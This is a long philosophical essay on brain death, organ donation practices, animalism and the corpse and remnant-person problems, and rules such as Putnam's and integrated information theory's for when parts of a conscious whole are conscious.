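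Nair-Collins and Miller (2017), in *Do the ‘brain dead’ merely appear to be alive?*, argue that defenders of brain death can't explain away the signs of life as an illusion created by technology. A pacemaker also keeps a heart beating artificially, and the circulation it produces is real. Nair-Collins and Miller also think the conventional view survives because doctors are not supposed to take vital organs from the living. That may be true, but it wouldn't show that the view is wrong, and their main argument doesn't depend on it.

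In *Refinements in the Organism as a Whole Rationale for Brain Death*, Bernat (2019) has since revised his position. He suggests that the criterion should be the loss of the "brain as a whole" rather than of every brain function. He ties death to the loss of the organism's emergent functions, which are functions of the whole that none of its parts has. He admits that both notions are still vague.

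### McMahan's two deaths

McMahan thinks the search for a single criterion was a mistake. He argues that people accepted brain death because it seemed to satisfy both the intuition that a person is gone once the capacity for consciousness is gone and the intuition that a human being dies as other animals do, when the body stops working as a unit. But the first intuition is about the subject, which stops existing when it irreversibly loses the capacity for consciousness, and the second is about the organism, which dies when its parts irreversibly stop working together. In an ordinary death the two events come so close together that nobody needs to tell them apart.

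McMahan supports the separation by comparing two patients who are both permanently unconscious and on ventilators. One has some brainstem activity, though too little for breathing, and the other has none. Their bodies do almost exactly the same things, and he sees no reason to call one organism alive and the other dead. He also thinks that once we know which functions a body has, there is no further fact about whether it is alive, only a question of which description best fits what we say in clear cases. That may be right about life, but it is much harder to accept that there is no further fact about whether a spinal frog feels the acid on its skin.

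The criteria give different results in three cases.

| Criterion for still being there | Brain-dead body on a ventilator | Permanently unconscious patient who breathes | Detached brain that still works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some function in the brain | No | Yes | Yes |
| Integrated working of the body | Yes, if stable | Yes | No, once the rest of the body has died |
| The Council's vital work | No | Yes | Yes if conscious, though it can't act |
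| Capacity for consciousness | No | No | Yes, if the brain can support it |

McMahan's *Brain Death* (2006), a conference talk, combines the second and fourth rows, using one for the organism and the other for the subject. On his view, the brain-dead body and the unconscious patient are living organisms whose subjects have gone, while a detached brain is a subject whose organism may have died. A doctor who examined the body the brain came from would find every sign of brain death, even though the brain was alive in a tank. McMahan argues that this brain is an organ, like a heart kept beating in a dish, and not an organism. Animalists, who think each of us is an organism, have to decide whether they agree that the detached brain is not one.

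The Council raised two objections to the idea of two deaths. The first is that it stretches the word "death" beyond its meaning, because we die as living things and not as persons. McMahan would lose little by giving up the word, since he could say instead that the subject has stopped existing. The second, more serious objection is that in the second case in the table it is very difficult to know that the capacity for consciousness has gone. The white paper cites an estimate that doctors misdiagnose about a third of patients in a chronic vegetative state, in which people open their eyes and breathe but show no sign of awareness. Brain scans have suggested that some of these patients can respond to their surroundings. Shewmon once thought that someone was dead once the cortex had died, but he changed his mind after meeting children who had no cerebral cortex and seemed to him to be conscious.

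McMahan accepts that this may be a good reason to use brain death in practice. But it supports brain death only as the safest evidence that a subject no longer exists, and leaves open whether the organism has died.

### Whether a donor can feel the knife

A brain-dead donor goes to the operating theatre with a beating heart. The ventilator runs until the surgeon removes the organs, as Greenberg (2001) explained in the *New Yorker*. When the surgeon makes the first cut, the donor's blood pressure, heart rate and stress hormone levels can rise. The limbs may also move unless a drug has paralysed the muscles. A patient whose anaesthetic was too light would react in much the same way.

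Anaesthetists have argued for decades about whether to give brain-dead organ donors a full anaesthetic. Some would do so in case the donors feel anything. Others reply that the dead have no pain to relieve, and that anaesthetising them would frighten families who have agreed to donation. Klessig (2024), an opponent of brain death, recalls a young donor who needed the same kinds and amounts of anaesthetic as any other patient. She contrasts him with the bodies a pathologist friend opens in the morgue, which need none.

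Her observation may well be accurate, but it doesn't show that the young man felt anything. Without the brain, the spinal cord can still move the limbs and drive the nerves that raise blood pressure. In someone with a high spinal injury, a full bladder can raise blood pressure dangerously even though the patient feels nothing from it. T.K. had no brain left, yet his blood pressure and heart rate often jumped together when his carers turned him or cleared his airway, and his leg moved when Shewmon pinched his shoulder.

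Inhaled anaesthetics stop people from moving largely by acting on the spinal cord, and they also relax the blood vessels. They would therefore calm a donor's body whether or not anyone was in pain, so their effect on donors isn't evidence of pain. Bodies in the morgue don't react because their spinal cords have had no blood for hours.

A brain-dead donor is in effect a human spinal animal, and Pflüger would have expected the donor's spinal cord to feel the surgeon's incision. If the reasons for doubting him are good, a donor whose brain has been destroyed almost certainly feels nothing.

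Misdiagnosis is a more realistic worry. Doctors check for coma, absent brainstem reflexes and no drive to breathe, but Busl and Greer (2009) report that hospitals differ widely in how they do this and that every step has pitfalls. The criterion also matters, because Britain requires only the death of the brainstem. The brainstem is usually the last part of the brain to fail, so its death usually means the rest has died too. But a stroke can destroy the brainstem first and leave the cortex alive for a time, unable to receive signals from the body or to move it. Whether the cortex could still support experience depends on whether the brainstem does more than activate it. The President's Council would not have counted such a patient as having total brain failure.

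The case of Jahi McMath, a California teenager, is harder to interpret. Her body survived for more than four years after doctors declared her dead, until June 2018. *Lessons from the Case of Jahi McMath* describes how Shewmon examined her, studied many video recordings and concluded that she no longer met the criteria for brain death and had become minimally conscious. If he was right, either the original diagnosis was wrong or her brain had recovered functions thought to be permanently lost. Recordings are weaker evidence than a full set of tests, because people selecting clips tend to pick those in which a movement follows a request.

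An anaesthetic would be a simple precaution against pain in a donor misdiagnosed as brain-dead, but it would not be enough, because the operation would still kill him. Anyone who thinks the risk of misdiagnosis is large enough to need an anaesthetic should probably want better tests before the operation starts.

### The law, and donors whose circulation restarts

The model statute requires that all functions of the entire brain have stopped, but standard tests for brain death can't show this. Some patients who meet every standard test criterion for brain death still release, from the base of the brain, a hormone that controls how much water the kidneys keep. In 2023 four American medical societies issued a joint guideline for adults and children that allows a declaration of death despite this kind of hormone release. They described brain death as the permanent loss of function of the brain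 as a whole, which is close to Bernat's revised criterion. A patient can therefore be declared dead under the guideline without meeting the literal requirement of the statute.

The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model statutes for the states, had set up a committee to remove the mismatch. The members could have weakened the statute to fit the tests or required tests that fit the statute, and they also had to consider people who object to brain death altogether. They could not agree, and the revision has been stalled since the commission paused it in 2023.

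Lizza (2015) notes that two states already give objectors some protection. New Jersey lets people who reject brain death be declared dead only by the older test of circulation and breathing, while New York allows doctors to accommodate a family's views but doesn't require it. The same body could therefore be legally dead in California and legally alive in New Jersey. This difference is tolerable in a rule about what doctors may do, but it makes no sense in a finding about whether an organism has died, and even less in one about whether anyone is conscious.

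Another dispute concerns donors who are not brain-dead. Their families have agreed to withdraw life support, and the doctors wait for the heart to stop. After about five minutes without circulation, they declare death. In a technique called normothermic regional perfusion, surgeons then connect the body to a pump that sends warm, oxygenated blood to the organs, and the heart sometimes starts beating again in the chest. Before starting the pump, they clamp the arteries to the head to keep the blood from reaching the brain.

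In 2021 the American College of Physicians called for a pause in the practice, objecting that doctors had declared the donor dead because circulation had stopped for good, and then restarted it. Defenders answer that the relevant circulation is the brain's, which never returns, and that the clamp only leaves the brain as it would have been without intervention. They also stress that the technique gives surgeons healthier organs, which matters to a family that wants the donation to succeed.

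The defence relies on counting a loss as permanent when nobody is going to reverse it. After five minutes without blood, a brain may still be able to recover if someone restores the flow, and research on revived pig brains has made the time limit for recovery look less fixed. McMahan argues in his talk that whether someone is alive at a given moment depends on their condition at that moment and can't depend on what others do later. If so, the surgeon's plan to clamp the arteries can't make the donor already dead. On McMahan's account, the subject would still exist, though unconscious, for as long as the brain kept the capacity to wake.

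Donors lose consciousness within seconds of the circulation stopping and cannot regain it while the brain has no blood, so they should not feel the operation. However, some blood might get past the clamps through smaller vessels, such as those that run beside the spinal cord. Surgeons can reduce this risk by draining the arteries above the clamps and monitoring blood flow and electrical activity in the head while the pump runs.

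## The corpse and the detached brain in the metaphysics of persons, 1990 to today

McMahan treats the subject and the organism as two things, so he can say that the subject has gone while the organism is still alive. Animalists think each of us is identical with a human organism, in the strict sense in which Mark Twain is identical with Samuel Clemens. If they are right, a patient who has permanently lost consciousness is still the man his wife married.

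The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animalism* (2014, revised February 2026) reports that animalists still appear to be a minority in the debate about personal identity. Their best-known argument starts with someone sitting in a chair. Olson (2004) states it in three premises in *Animalism and the Corpse Problem*.

1. There is a human animal in your chair.
2. That animal thinks, and its thoughts are the same as yours. It has your brain, your surroundings and your history, so it is hard to see what could stop it.
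3. If you share your thoughts with something other than yourself, you can't know that you are not that thing.

If you were not the animal, two beings would be thinking your thoughts. Any reason you had for believing that you were not the animal would also lead the animal to wrongly believe that it was not the animal, so you could never tell which of the two you were.

Few people want to deny that there is an animal sitting in your chair, but Sydney Shoemaker denied that it thinks. He argued that mental states must have their effects in the thinker who has them. A transplanted cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain, would carry those effects into another animal's head, so he concluded that the thinker can't be an animal. Lynne Rudder Baker held that the animal constitutes you, as a piece of marble constitutes a statue, and that it can't refer to itself as "I". But she allowed it simpler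 experiences such as toothache, which she thought you have only because the animal does.

### What an organism needs in order to persist

Animalism does not specify what an animal needs to continue existing. Most animalists say that it must stay alive, so each of us ceases to exist at death (the termination thesis) and the corpse is something else.

One argument for it comes from Peter van Inwagen's *Material Beings* (1990), in which he asks when smaller things make up a larger one. *Plenitude, Pluralism and Neo-Lockean Persons* reconstructs his reasoning. Two people do not create a third object by shaking hands, even if someone glues their hands together or melts the flesh until no boundary shows. A carpenter joins pieces of wood in much the same ways, so joining them can't create a chair either. Van Inwagen concluded that particles compose something only while their activities constitute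 a life. On this view, there are cats and oak trees, but where we think we see a chair there are only particles arranged like one.

The termination thesis follows. When a cat dies, its particles stop taking part in a life and no longer compose anything, so the cat no longer exists. But the argument depends on the claim that fastening living things together never produces a new object. *Plenitude, Pluralism and Neo-Lockean Persons* replies that someone could make a new object, a whip, by gluing short snakes together. Whether this persuades readers probably depends on whether they already accept that objects such as whips exist.

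Olson supports the thesis without denying that furniture exists. A corpse keeps its shape as a marble statue does, because its materials are stable. A living body is more like a fountain, since matter constantly flows through it, and it keeps its form only by repairing damage, digesting food and removing waste. John Locke called this activity a life and made the identity of an animal depend on it. If Locke was right, an animal ceases to exist when its life stops and can't restart. Olson admits that freezing makes this moment hard to identify, because it stops decay, but he thinks this shows only that the boundary is blurred.

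If an organism's survival depends on its life continuing rather than on keeping its shape, it could survive drastic surgery. According to Hermida, in *Thought experiments, sentience, and animalism*, van Inwagen thought that a person could become a severed head or even a naked brain if machines kept its cells alive, because the brain would still coordinate its own activities. In 1997 Olson said much the same about a severed head, and denied that the headless remains would be an organism. By that reasoning, a guillotined prisoner would survive as a head for as long as it stayed alive. Shewmon's patient T.K., whose body lasted two decades without a working brain, makes Olson's claim about the remains harder to defend.

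### The corpse problem

Shoemaker and Baker turned the argument from the chair against the animalists. Olson reconstructs their objection as follows.

1. When you die, you will ordinarily leave a corpse.
2. Your death won't bring a new object into existence, so the thing that will be your corpse exists already. It is in your chair now, made of the same matter as you.
3. It is physically just like you, with the same brain and surroundings, so it thinks what you think.
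4. If you share your thoughts with it, you can't know that you are not it.
5. It is not an animal, because animals cease to exist when they die.
6. So you can't know that you are an animal.

In this argument, the future corpse thinks while its brain still works. The worry is that every living human body therefore contains two subjects. Nobody in this dispute holds that the corpse goes on thinking after death, although Parmenides held that a dead man goes on perceiving the cold.

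Hunks of matter raise the same problem as corpses. In *Problems for Animalism*, Zimmerman (2008) points out that the argument from the chair applies equally well to the hunk of matter in the chair, whose particles were recently scattered and soon will be again. The hunk also has a working brain, so the argument implies that you are a hunk of matter. Roderick Chisholm found that absurd. He concluded from a similar argument that nothing made of changeable parts can be you, so you must be a tiny particle or something like one of Leibniz's indivisible substances.

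One reply is that the corpse is a new object. Olson argues that premises 2 and 5 undermine each other. The reason to think an animal can't outlast its death is that living things and corpses persist in such different ways that nothing could be first one and then the other. But that is equally a reason to think a corpse was never alive. If the animal ends at death, the corpse begins then, so it isn't already sitting in your chair while you are alive.

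This view has the same problem as Aquinas's view that a corpse is a new body with new scars. It implies that the corpse never had a pulse, which is hard to believe.

Other animalists, including van Inwagen and Trenton Merricks, deny premise 1, saying that the coffin contains particles arranged like a body, but no body. Campbell and McMahan (2016), in *Animalism and the Varieties of Conjoined Twinning*, report that Olson has since become inclined to agree. Zimmerman thinks this undercuts the argument for animalism, because the best reason for believing in the animal in the chair is that it obviously exists, and brains and rocks exist just as obviously. Someone who denies that most of the objects we seem to see exist should therefore be less confident that the animal does.

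Campbell and McMahan add that opponents of animalism could treat organisms in the same way, by saying that when a patient permanently loses the capacity for consciousness, the particles on the bed stop composing anything, even if the heart still beats. Olson argues in defence that if any particles are unified, those of a live cat are. Campbell and McMahan answer that experience gives a better reason to believe in a composite thing than biological activity does. They seem right, because it is hard to make sense of a pain that nobody has, whereas one could in principle describe digestion particle by particle.

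Fred Feldman, William Carter, David Mackie and Michael Ayers reject premise 5. They think an animal usually survives its death as a corpse and ceases to exist only when the corpse falls apart. On their view, the body in the chair is the animal, so there is no second thinker. Ordinary speech supports their view, since we talk about dead dogs and about visiting someone's grandmother in the churchyard.

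Philosophers who think an animal continues to exist as a corpse have to explain what keeps it in existence. One proposal is that a later thing is the same animal if its particles are arranged as they are largely because of the animal's life. Olson objects that a fire might destroy all of a corpse except one finger. The finger's particles owe their arrangement to the animal's life, so the proposal implies that the animal has survived as a finger. Requiring most of the particles to remain doesn't help, because an organism can lose any number of its parts as long as its vital organs or suitable machines keep it alive. And if the later thing must be an organism, defenders of the proposal have to explain what makes a lifeless thing an organism.

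Mackie's version may escape this objection, because he requires the body to keep enough of the organisation that makes it fit for life, and a finger plainly doesn't. But then it is unclear what happens to the guillotined prisoner, whose organisation is divided between the head and the trunk. Mackie could say that the prisoner ceased to exist when the blade fell, or that he is now in two pieces. The second answer makes it easier to say that his family buried him.

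For someone afraid of the grave, the question of whether we become corpses matters less than it seems to. Lucretius mocked the man who pictured birds tearing at his corpse and imagined himself there. If Feldman is right, the man will be there, because he will be the corpse, and his only mistake is to suppose that he will feel the birds. An animal can continue to exist after losing the capacity for experience, and those who think we become corpses don't claim that corpses feel anything.

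The termination thesis implies that a person no longer exists after death, but it doesn't rule out experience in the remains. Ruling that out requires the further claim that only living organisms can have experiences.

### The remnant person

In 2007 Mark Johnston challenged animalists with the case of a brain that surgeons have removed and are keeping alive for transplant into another head. He called whoever would be thinking there a remnant person. Olson (2016) sets out the difficulty for animalism in *The remnant-person problem*.

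1. Suppose that the detached brain still supports thought and experience. Then something has those experiences, and because it is psychologically like you, it is a person.
2. If you are an organism, you are not in the vat. You are the brainless body on the operating table.
3. So the person in the vat is someone else.
4. She was not there before the operation, because then there would have been two people inside your skin.
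5. So the surgeons created a person by cutting away the rest of a body.

Johnston thought that detaching a brain from the rest of the body could not bring a person into being. Removing tissue might do so if the tissue was suppressing mental life, as a tumour in a fetus's brain might, but your chest and legs weren't suppressing anything. Olson adds that animalists face the opposite problem when the brain is transplanted. On their view, the recipient is an organism that existed before the transplant and was never a brain in a vat. The person in the vat therefore seems to cease to exist because she is given a heart and lungs.

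Olson grants the first step only for the sake of argument, and says it is not at all obvious. He also notes that Johnston's principle needs an exception. If surgeons put each half of your brain into a different head, two people might wake up. You can't be both of them, so the operation would have created at least one. Perhaps the principle covers only cuts that leave the brain whole. That would also allow for Aristotle's insects, each of which became two perceivers when cut in half.

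Olson then considers whether the person in the vat could be you, an animal the surgeons have pared down to its brain. But the body on the table may still be alive, and if its metabolism has continued without a break through the operation, it is hard to see how it could be a different animal from the one the surgeons started with. If it were, the surgeons would have created a new organism just by removing what would have been one of its organs.

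Or perhaps you are now in two places, with your brain in the vat and the rest of you on the table. If someone then gives the body a new brain, you seem to have two brains, and you could just as well have ten.

Rory Madden proposed in 2011 that if your brain were removed and kept in a vat, you would stay on the table and think with a brain that was no longer part of you. Whytt had a similar idea when he allowed one soul to act in separated parts. Madden argues that the brain would support beliefs such as "I was born in Leeds" and "I can reach the top shelf", which are true of the body but not of the brain. He thinks we should interpret beliefs so that as many as possible count as knowledge, which favours taking "I" to refer to the body. But he concedes that after long enough in the vat, the brain would support so many new beliefs about its surroundings that "I" would come to refer to the brain.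 A new person would then have appeared without further surgery. It is also doubtful that the reference of "I" settles who feels what, because a headache in the vat doesn't depend on beliefs about where you were born or what you can reach.

Animalists could also deny that there is anyone in the vat. If particles compose something only when they constitute a life, and the particles of a detached brain don't, then there is no brain to think. Olson finds this drastic but not obviously worse than the other proposals. It does seem worse in one respect, because animalists who grant that there is experience in the vat would have to say that nobody has it.

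Olson concludes that the problem has no really satisfying solution, but he argues that Johnston has much the same problem. In Johnston's view, an organism constitutes you now, and a naked brain would constitute you in the vat. Johnston therefore has to explain why the brain doesn't constitute a person while it is still in your head. If it did, your head would contain a second, brain-sized person.

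*Plenitude, Pluralism and Neo-Lockean Persons* explains this using a cat called Tibbles. If someone cuts off Tibbles' tail, what was only part of a cat becomes all there is of him, but no new cat is created. Similarly, the person in the vat was there all along and has been mutilated much more severely.

This is a good answer to the question of where she came from, but it requires her to have shared her matter and experiences with an animal that was not her. *Plenitude, Pluralism and Neo-Lockean Persons* accepts this for dogs as well as people, and denies that two subjects in the same place are objectionable. It even allows that the animal thinks "I", but says that the word refers to the person. That may avoid the puzzle about how you know which one you are, but the person and the animal still both feel every toothache.

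### Recent animalist replies

Lim (2023), in *What the Remnant Person Problem Really Implies*, argues that an animalist can accept that you would become the person in the vat. Many animalists say that someone could survive as a permanently unconscious body, so they already deny that we need psychological continuity to persist. Lim thinks they should also deny that we need biological continuity. Psychological continuity would then be enough in some cases, though not necessary in all. Lim takes this to favour the view that there is no informative general rule for what our survival requires.

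*The Hybrid Account of Personal Persistence* holds that either kind of continuity is enough for a person to persist and that at least one is necessary. The difficulty comes when the two separate, as when a thinking cerebrum is in the vat and a breathing body is on the table. Francescotti, in *Animalism with Psychology*, begins with the proposal that you are whichever physical continuation of you has the most psychological continuity with you. You would then be the cerebrum. But if the cerebrum had died during the operation, you would have been the body on the table, even though nothing about that body was different. This conflicts with Bernard Williams's principle that whether a later individual is you depends only on the two of you and how you are related.

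Hermida argues from neuroscience that the person and the animal would never separate. The brainstem coordinates breathing, heart rate and the cycle of sleep and waking, and the hypothalamus, just above it, regulates hormones and temperature. Hermida concludes that if surgeons moved your whole brain to a vat, the organism would go with it, so the person in the vat would be you and you would still be an animal.

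Hermida thinks that you stay behind if only your cerebrum is transplanted. She follows Antonio Damasio and Jaak Panksepp, who hold that the self has layers and that the higher ones can't exist without the lowest, a feeling of the body's own condition that comes mainly from the brainstem. A cerebrum alone would therefore have no experiences, and in a new head it would supply your memories to somebody else. The body left behind might still feel pain. Rats that lose their cortex when very young still play, and some children born without a cortex smile when spoken to and prefer certain kinds of music.

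This reply has the advantage that evidence can count for or against it. T.K.'s long survival already seems to count against the claim that the organism goes where the brain goes. Hermida thinks that Olson conceded too much to Shewmon on this point, and that the brain's coordination is essential to a human organism. She acknowledges that only a minority of neuroscientists share her view of feeling below the cortex. Damasio holds, and Cabanis would have agreed, that the self depends on signals from the internal organs, so a brain in a vat might not have a self.

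### Thinking parts

The remnant person raises a question that also applies to people who have never had surgery. If your brain could think in a vat, it is hard to see why it isn't thinking now. The same goes for your head, your body from the waist up, and all of you except your right leg. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that the argument from the chair can be adapted to each of them. For example, there is a head where you are, it is thinking, and you are the thinker there, so you are a head. But you can't be all these things, so an animalist needs a reason to choose the whole animal.

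| Answer | Does the brain think in the head? | Does it think in the vat? | What removal does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The brain is the subject | Yes | Yes | Changes its surroundings |
| Only the whole organism thinks | No | Only if the organism has become a brain | Pares the thinker down or leaves no thinker in the vat |
| The brain becomes a subject on removal | No | Yes | Starts a new thinker |

Campbell and McMahan think the subject of experience is the functional brain, the part whose working gives us the capacity for consciousness. The organism is conscious only in the sense that it has a conscious part, just as a car honks only because its horn does. On their view, the detached brain is much less mysterious, because the same subject is there before and after the brain is removed.

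Campbell and McMahan support the view with the real case of Abigail and Brittany Hensel, conjoined twins with two heads on one torso. Each twin has her own thoughts and feels only her own side of the body, but they share a liver and a single large intestine, and their organs work together as one system. If there are two subjects and one organism, at least one subject is not an organism. An animalist could reply that there are two overlapping organisms. This is somewhat plausible because the twins have two hearts and two stomachs, but it would be harder to defend for twins who shared everything below the neck, which Campbell and McMahan think is physically possible.

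Olson objects that a brain in a jar of formaldehyde is still a brain, so if he is his brain, he could end up in the jar. Campbell and McMahan avoid this by saying that the functional brain ceases to exist when it loses the capacity for consciousness. This raises the corpse problem again for the brain. If the dead brain was there all along, it was physically just like the functional brain and should have been conscious too. They answer, as Olson did in 2004, that the dead brain is a new object. Their view therefore has the same drawback, since it implies that a tumour removed from a dead brain grew in a different brain.

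The answer that only the whole organism thinks is simplest if the other candidates don't exist. On van Inwagen's rule, there is no such thing as all of you except your right leg, so it can't be what thinks. Rooney (2025), in *Hylomorphism and Persons in Odd Situations*, reaches a similar result from Aquinas. On this view, one substance can't have other substances as parts. When an oxygen atom joins a molecule in your blood, it changes in kind and stops being a substance.

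If the same is true of a brain, your head contains no separate thinker, though one might appear when a surgeon removes the brain. Olson allows that followers of Aristotle may see no mystery in this, but he finds their view hard to understand. Many of the brain's cells would be doing the same work just before and just after the operation, so a defender of the view needs to say more about what the change in kind consists of.

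If the brain becomes a subject only when it is removed, a brain in a living head would be no more sentient than a liver, yet it would become a rational being once surgeons took away its surroundings. It would lose sentience again if they put it back. Olson finds this as hard to believe as the creation of a person by surgery.

Michael Burke suggested that no person can be a proper part of another person. One could then say that the brain thinks all along but becomes a person only when it leaves the head. This might settle how to use the word "person", but the brain and the person it is part of would both still be thinking. To avoid that, one would have to say that the brain has no experience of its own while it is part of a conscious whole, and that claim needs a defence.

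## Rules for when a part of a conscious whole is itself conscious, 1967 to today

Aristotle never explained why an insect becomes two perceivers only when someone cuts it in half. To do so, he needed an anti-nesting principle, a rule that denies experience to a part of a conscious whole or to a whole made of conscious parts. Anyone who thinks a brain begins to have experience only when surgeons remove it from the head needs such a rule too.

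Since 1967 philosophers and neuroscientists have proposed several rules, which differ on whether the part or the whole lacks experience. Under Hilary Putnam's rule, the parts have experience and the whole does not, while metaphysicians who think that consciousness is maximal hold the reverse. In integrated information theory, the answer depends on a calculation.

### Putnam's swarm of bees

Putnam argued in *The Nature of Mental States* that pain is a functional state, one defined by how it connects an organism's senses, its other states and its behaviour, whatever the organism is made of. An octopus could then be in pain even if its brain had little in common with ours. Putnam's hypothesis has four clauses.

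1. Anything that can feel pain is a probabilistic automaton, meaning that its present state and its sensory inputs fix how likely each next state and each movement is. (Putnam admitted that this is true of everything under some description.)
2. It has a certain kind of organisation, which probably includes something like preferences, an ability to learn, and sensors that respond to damage.
3. It has no division into parts that each have that kind of organisation.
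4. It is in pain when, and only when, it receives certain inputs.

Putnam included the third clause to stop swarms of bees from counting as "single pain feelers". A swarm can behave rather like one large animal, as Diderot had noticed, so it might meet the second clause. If each bee also meets it, the third clause implies that the bees can feel pain and the swarm can't.

Critics usually object that Putnam's rule is ad hoc. If pain depends only on organisation, and a swarm has the right organisation, it is hard to see why the bees' own feelings should matter. In *Combining Minds*, a thesis on whether minds can have other minds as parts, Roelofs (2015) cites Eric Schwitzgebel's objection that Putnam never explains why a swarm that feels pain would be absurd.

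Roelofs also describes two imaginary cases that make the clause look arbitrary. In Ned Block's case, a man eats and breathes in microscopic conscious beings until they make up his body and brain. He behaves as before, and it seems wrong to conclude that he has stopped feeling anything. In Schwitzgebel's case, friendly aliens the size of elephants turn out to have swarms of slightly conscious insects where we have nerve cells. Someone who learned this after enjoying their conversation would need a very good reason to decide that the aliens were not conscious.

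Putnam's third clause also gives strange results for real animals. A rat's isolated spinal cord can learn to avoid shocks. If it also turned out to have something like preferences, a rat would divide into a front part and a back part that each met the second clause, and the third clause would imply that the intact rat had never felt pain. Putnam could reply that the cord has this organisation only once it is disconnected. That claim about spinal cords might be true, but a rule about swarms can't establish it.

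### All of Martha except a finger

In *Against the Doctrine of Microphysical Supervenience* (1998), Trenton Merricks argued that a thing's atoms and their arrangement do not fix all its intrinsic properties, meaning those it has regardless of what is around it. In *Maximality and Microphysical Supervenience* (2003), Sider restates the argument using an example of two women.

1. Mary has lost her right index finger. Martha is exactly like Mary, atom for atom, except that she still has hers.
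2. Call everything in Martha except that finger Martha-minus. Martha-minus is an exact duplicate of Mary.
3. Mary is conscious.
4. Martha-minus is not conscious. Otherwise there would be two conscious beings in Martha's chair, and thousands more if we left out other small pieces instead.
5. Being conscious is an intrinsic property.
6. So two exact duplicates can differ in an intrinsic property, and atoms don't fix everything.

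Sider rejects the fifth step. He says consciousness is *maximal*, meaning roughly that large parts of a conscious thing are not themselves conscious, because they are parts of it. Many ordinary words work like this. All of a house except one window is not a second house, though it would have been a house if the window had never existed. Similarly, Martha-minus has a working brain and fails to count as conscious only because it is attached to a finger.

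If that is right, amputating the finger makes Martha-minus eligible to be conscious without changing anything inside it. It would be very odd for a stream of experience to begin because a finger was removed.

Sider agrees that it would be absurd for Martha-minus to change suddenly from having no inner life to having a woman's, but he denies that this happens. He introduces a second property, conscious*, which a thing has if it meets every requirement for consciousness except not being part of something larger. Martha-minus is already conscious* before the operation, because it shares Martha's brain and thinks her thoughts. In his view, we reserve the word "conscious" for the largest candidate because it is convenient to count one person rather than several overlapping ones.

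Merricks (2003), in *Maximality and Consciousness*, replies that this only renames the crowd he was trying to avoid. If thousands of things in his chair have everything that matters about consciousness, he says, then a haircut kills some of them, and his wife is married to many of them. He adds that he could no longer tell by introspection that he was conscious, since introspection would be exactly the same for a being with only the starred property. Merricks agrees with Sider that large parts of a person are not conscious, but he thinks the atoms in such a part compose nothing at all, so there is no Martha-minus that could be deprived of anything.

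The haircut doesn't seem to be a serious problem, because no experience stops when the hair falls. But Merricks is right that Sider's rule is about how to use the word "conscious". We can't use it to determine whether a brain in a living head feels anything, because on Sider's view the brain may have all the feeling there is and still not count as conscious. The rule makes it less mysterious how a detached brain could become a subject, but only by allowing that the same experiences were already in it.

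Alexander Pruss raises a different objection in *Functionalism and maximalism* (2019), which adapts John Searle's story of a clerk who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, without understanding the language. Pruss gives the clerk one stylus and one wax tablet. Functionalists, who define mental states by what those states do, seem committed to saying that the clerk, stylus and tablet together form a conscious system. But the clerk is by far the largest part of that system and is obviously conscious too.

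Sider can avoid this problem because the clerk's thoughts differ from the system's: the clerk is bored while the system is discussing something in Chinese. Merricks, in a footnote, takes Sider's rule to exclude only parts that have the same thoughts as the whole. On that reading, the rule doesn't apply to the clerk, or to a spinal cord or an octopus's arm if these have feelings of their own.

### The exclusion rule

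Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi began to develop in the early 2000s, offers a rule about experience rather than about words. In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) start from features that they think every experience must have. For example, an experience is unified, and it is definite, which means that it includes what it includes and no more. They then ask what a physical system must be like to have these features.

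The theory's central quantity, written φ, measures how far a system is more than its parts. It equals the smallest change that any division of the system would make to how its units affect one another. Two unconnected computers have a joint φ of zero because separating them changes nothing.

Under the exclusion rule, when systems overlap, only the one with the highest φ is conscious. The theory calls this system a *complex*, and a second quantity, capital Φ, measures how much consciousness it has. According to *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* (2018), early versions of the theory allowed complexes to overlap, and the third version introduced the rule.

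In an example with invented values, a brain has two halves joined by a thick bundle of fibres. The whole has a φ of 5, and each half considered alone has a φ of 2. Someone then cuts the bundle a little at a time.

| State of the link | Whole | Left half | Right half | What is conscious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 5 | 2 | 2 | The whole |
| Partly cut | 3 | 2 | 2 | The whole |
| Almost cut through | 1 | 2 | 2 | Each half |
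| Cut through | 0 | 2 | 2 | Each half |

At first the whole has the highest value, so the halves have no experience of their own. As the link gets thinner, the whole's value falls, and once it is below 2 the halves take over. The whole then stops being a subject and two new subjects begin, although neither half's value has changed. (In a real brain the halves' values would probably change as well, because each half would lose signals from the other.)

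This rule gives an answer to Aristotle's question about the divided insect. The back half could be capable of sensing before the cut and still not be a perceiver, because it belongs to something with a higher φ. The rule also allows a possibility he didn't consider. If the two ends of the insect are only loosely connected, each may have had a higher φ than the whole all along, in which case there were two perceivers before the cut.

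The rule excludes only systems that overlap. *System Integrated Information* (2022) describes a model of eight units, A to H, that separates into three complexes (A to E, F alone, and G with H). An animal could similarly have one complex in its cortex and another in its spinal cord, so the theory doesn't rule out Pflüger's view that the spinal cord can feel. Nobody has made the measurements needed to tell whether such a complex exists.

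This theory avoids the problem of Martha's finger. The complex in a human being is supposed to be some part of the brain, so neither Martha nor Martha-minus is the thing that is conscious, and losing a finger doesn't change that thing. The guillotine probably doesn't create or destroy a subject at the moment of the cut either, because the blade passes through the neck rather than the brain. The subject in the severed head would be the one that existed before the cut, and it would last until lack of oxygen broke up the complex.

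### The case against exclusion

At some point between the second and third rows of the table, cutting one more fibre takes the whole from just above 2 to just below it, and one subject becomes two. This is awkward because in IIT the change determines whether an experience exists, whereas Sider could treat the change in Martha-minus as a change in what we call it.

An exact tie between the whole brain and its halves creates a worse problem. *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates* (2026) defines a complex as having a higher φ than every system that overlaps it. If the whole and both halves have a φ of exactly 2, none of them qualifies, so the brain's consciousness would vanish at that point and return when the next fibre broke. Roelofs describes an earlier version of the rule that gave ties to the larger system, which avoids the gap but looks like a convention.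 *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* raises a related problem about scale: if nerve cells and whole lobes of the brain had equally high values, the rule could not determine at which of them experience occurs.

In the first of his two defenses of the rule, Tononi appeals to the definiteness of experience. Roelofs answers that a person's experience can have a definite boundary while something inside her has another experience with its own boundary, just as a country with definite borders can contain provinces with theirs. This objection seems decisive. Just as Haller could not tell from his own feelings what his severed finger felt, a person with a whole brain can't tell from her own experience whether one of its halves has a separate experience.

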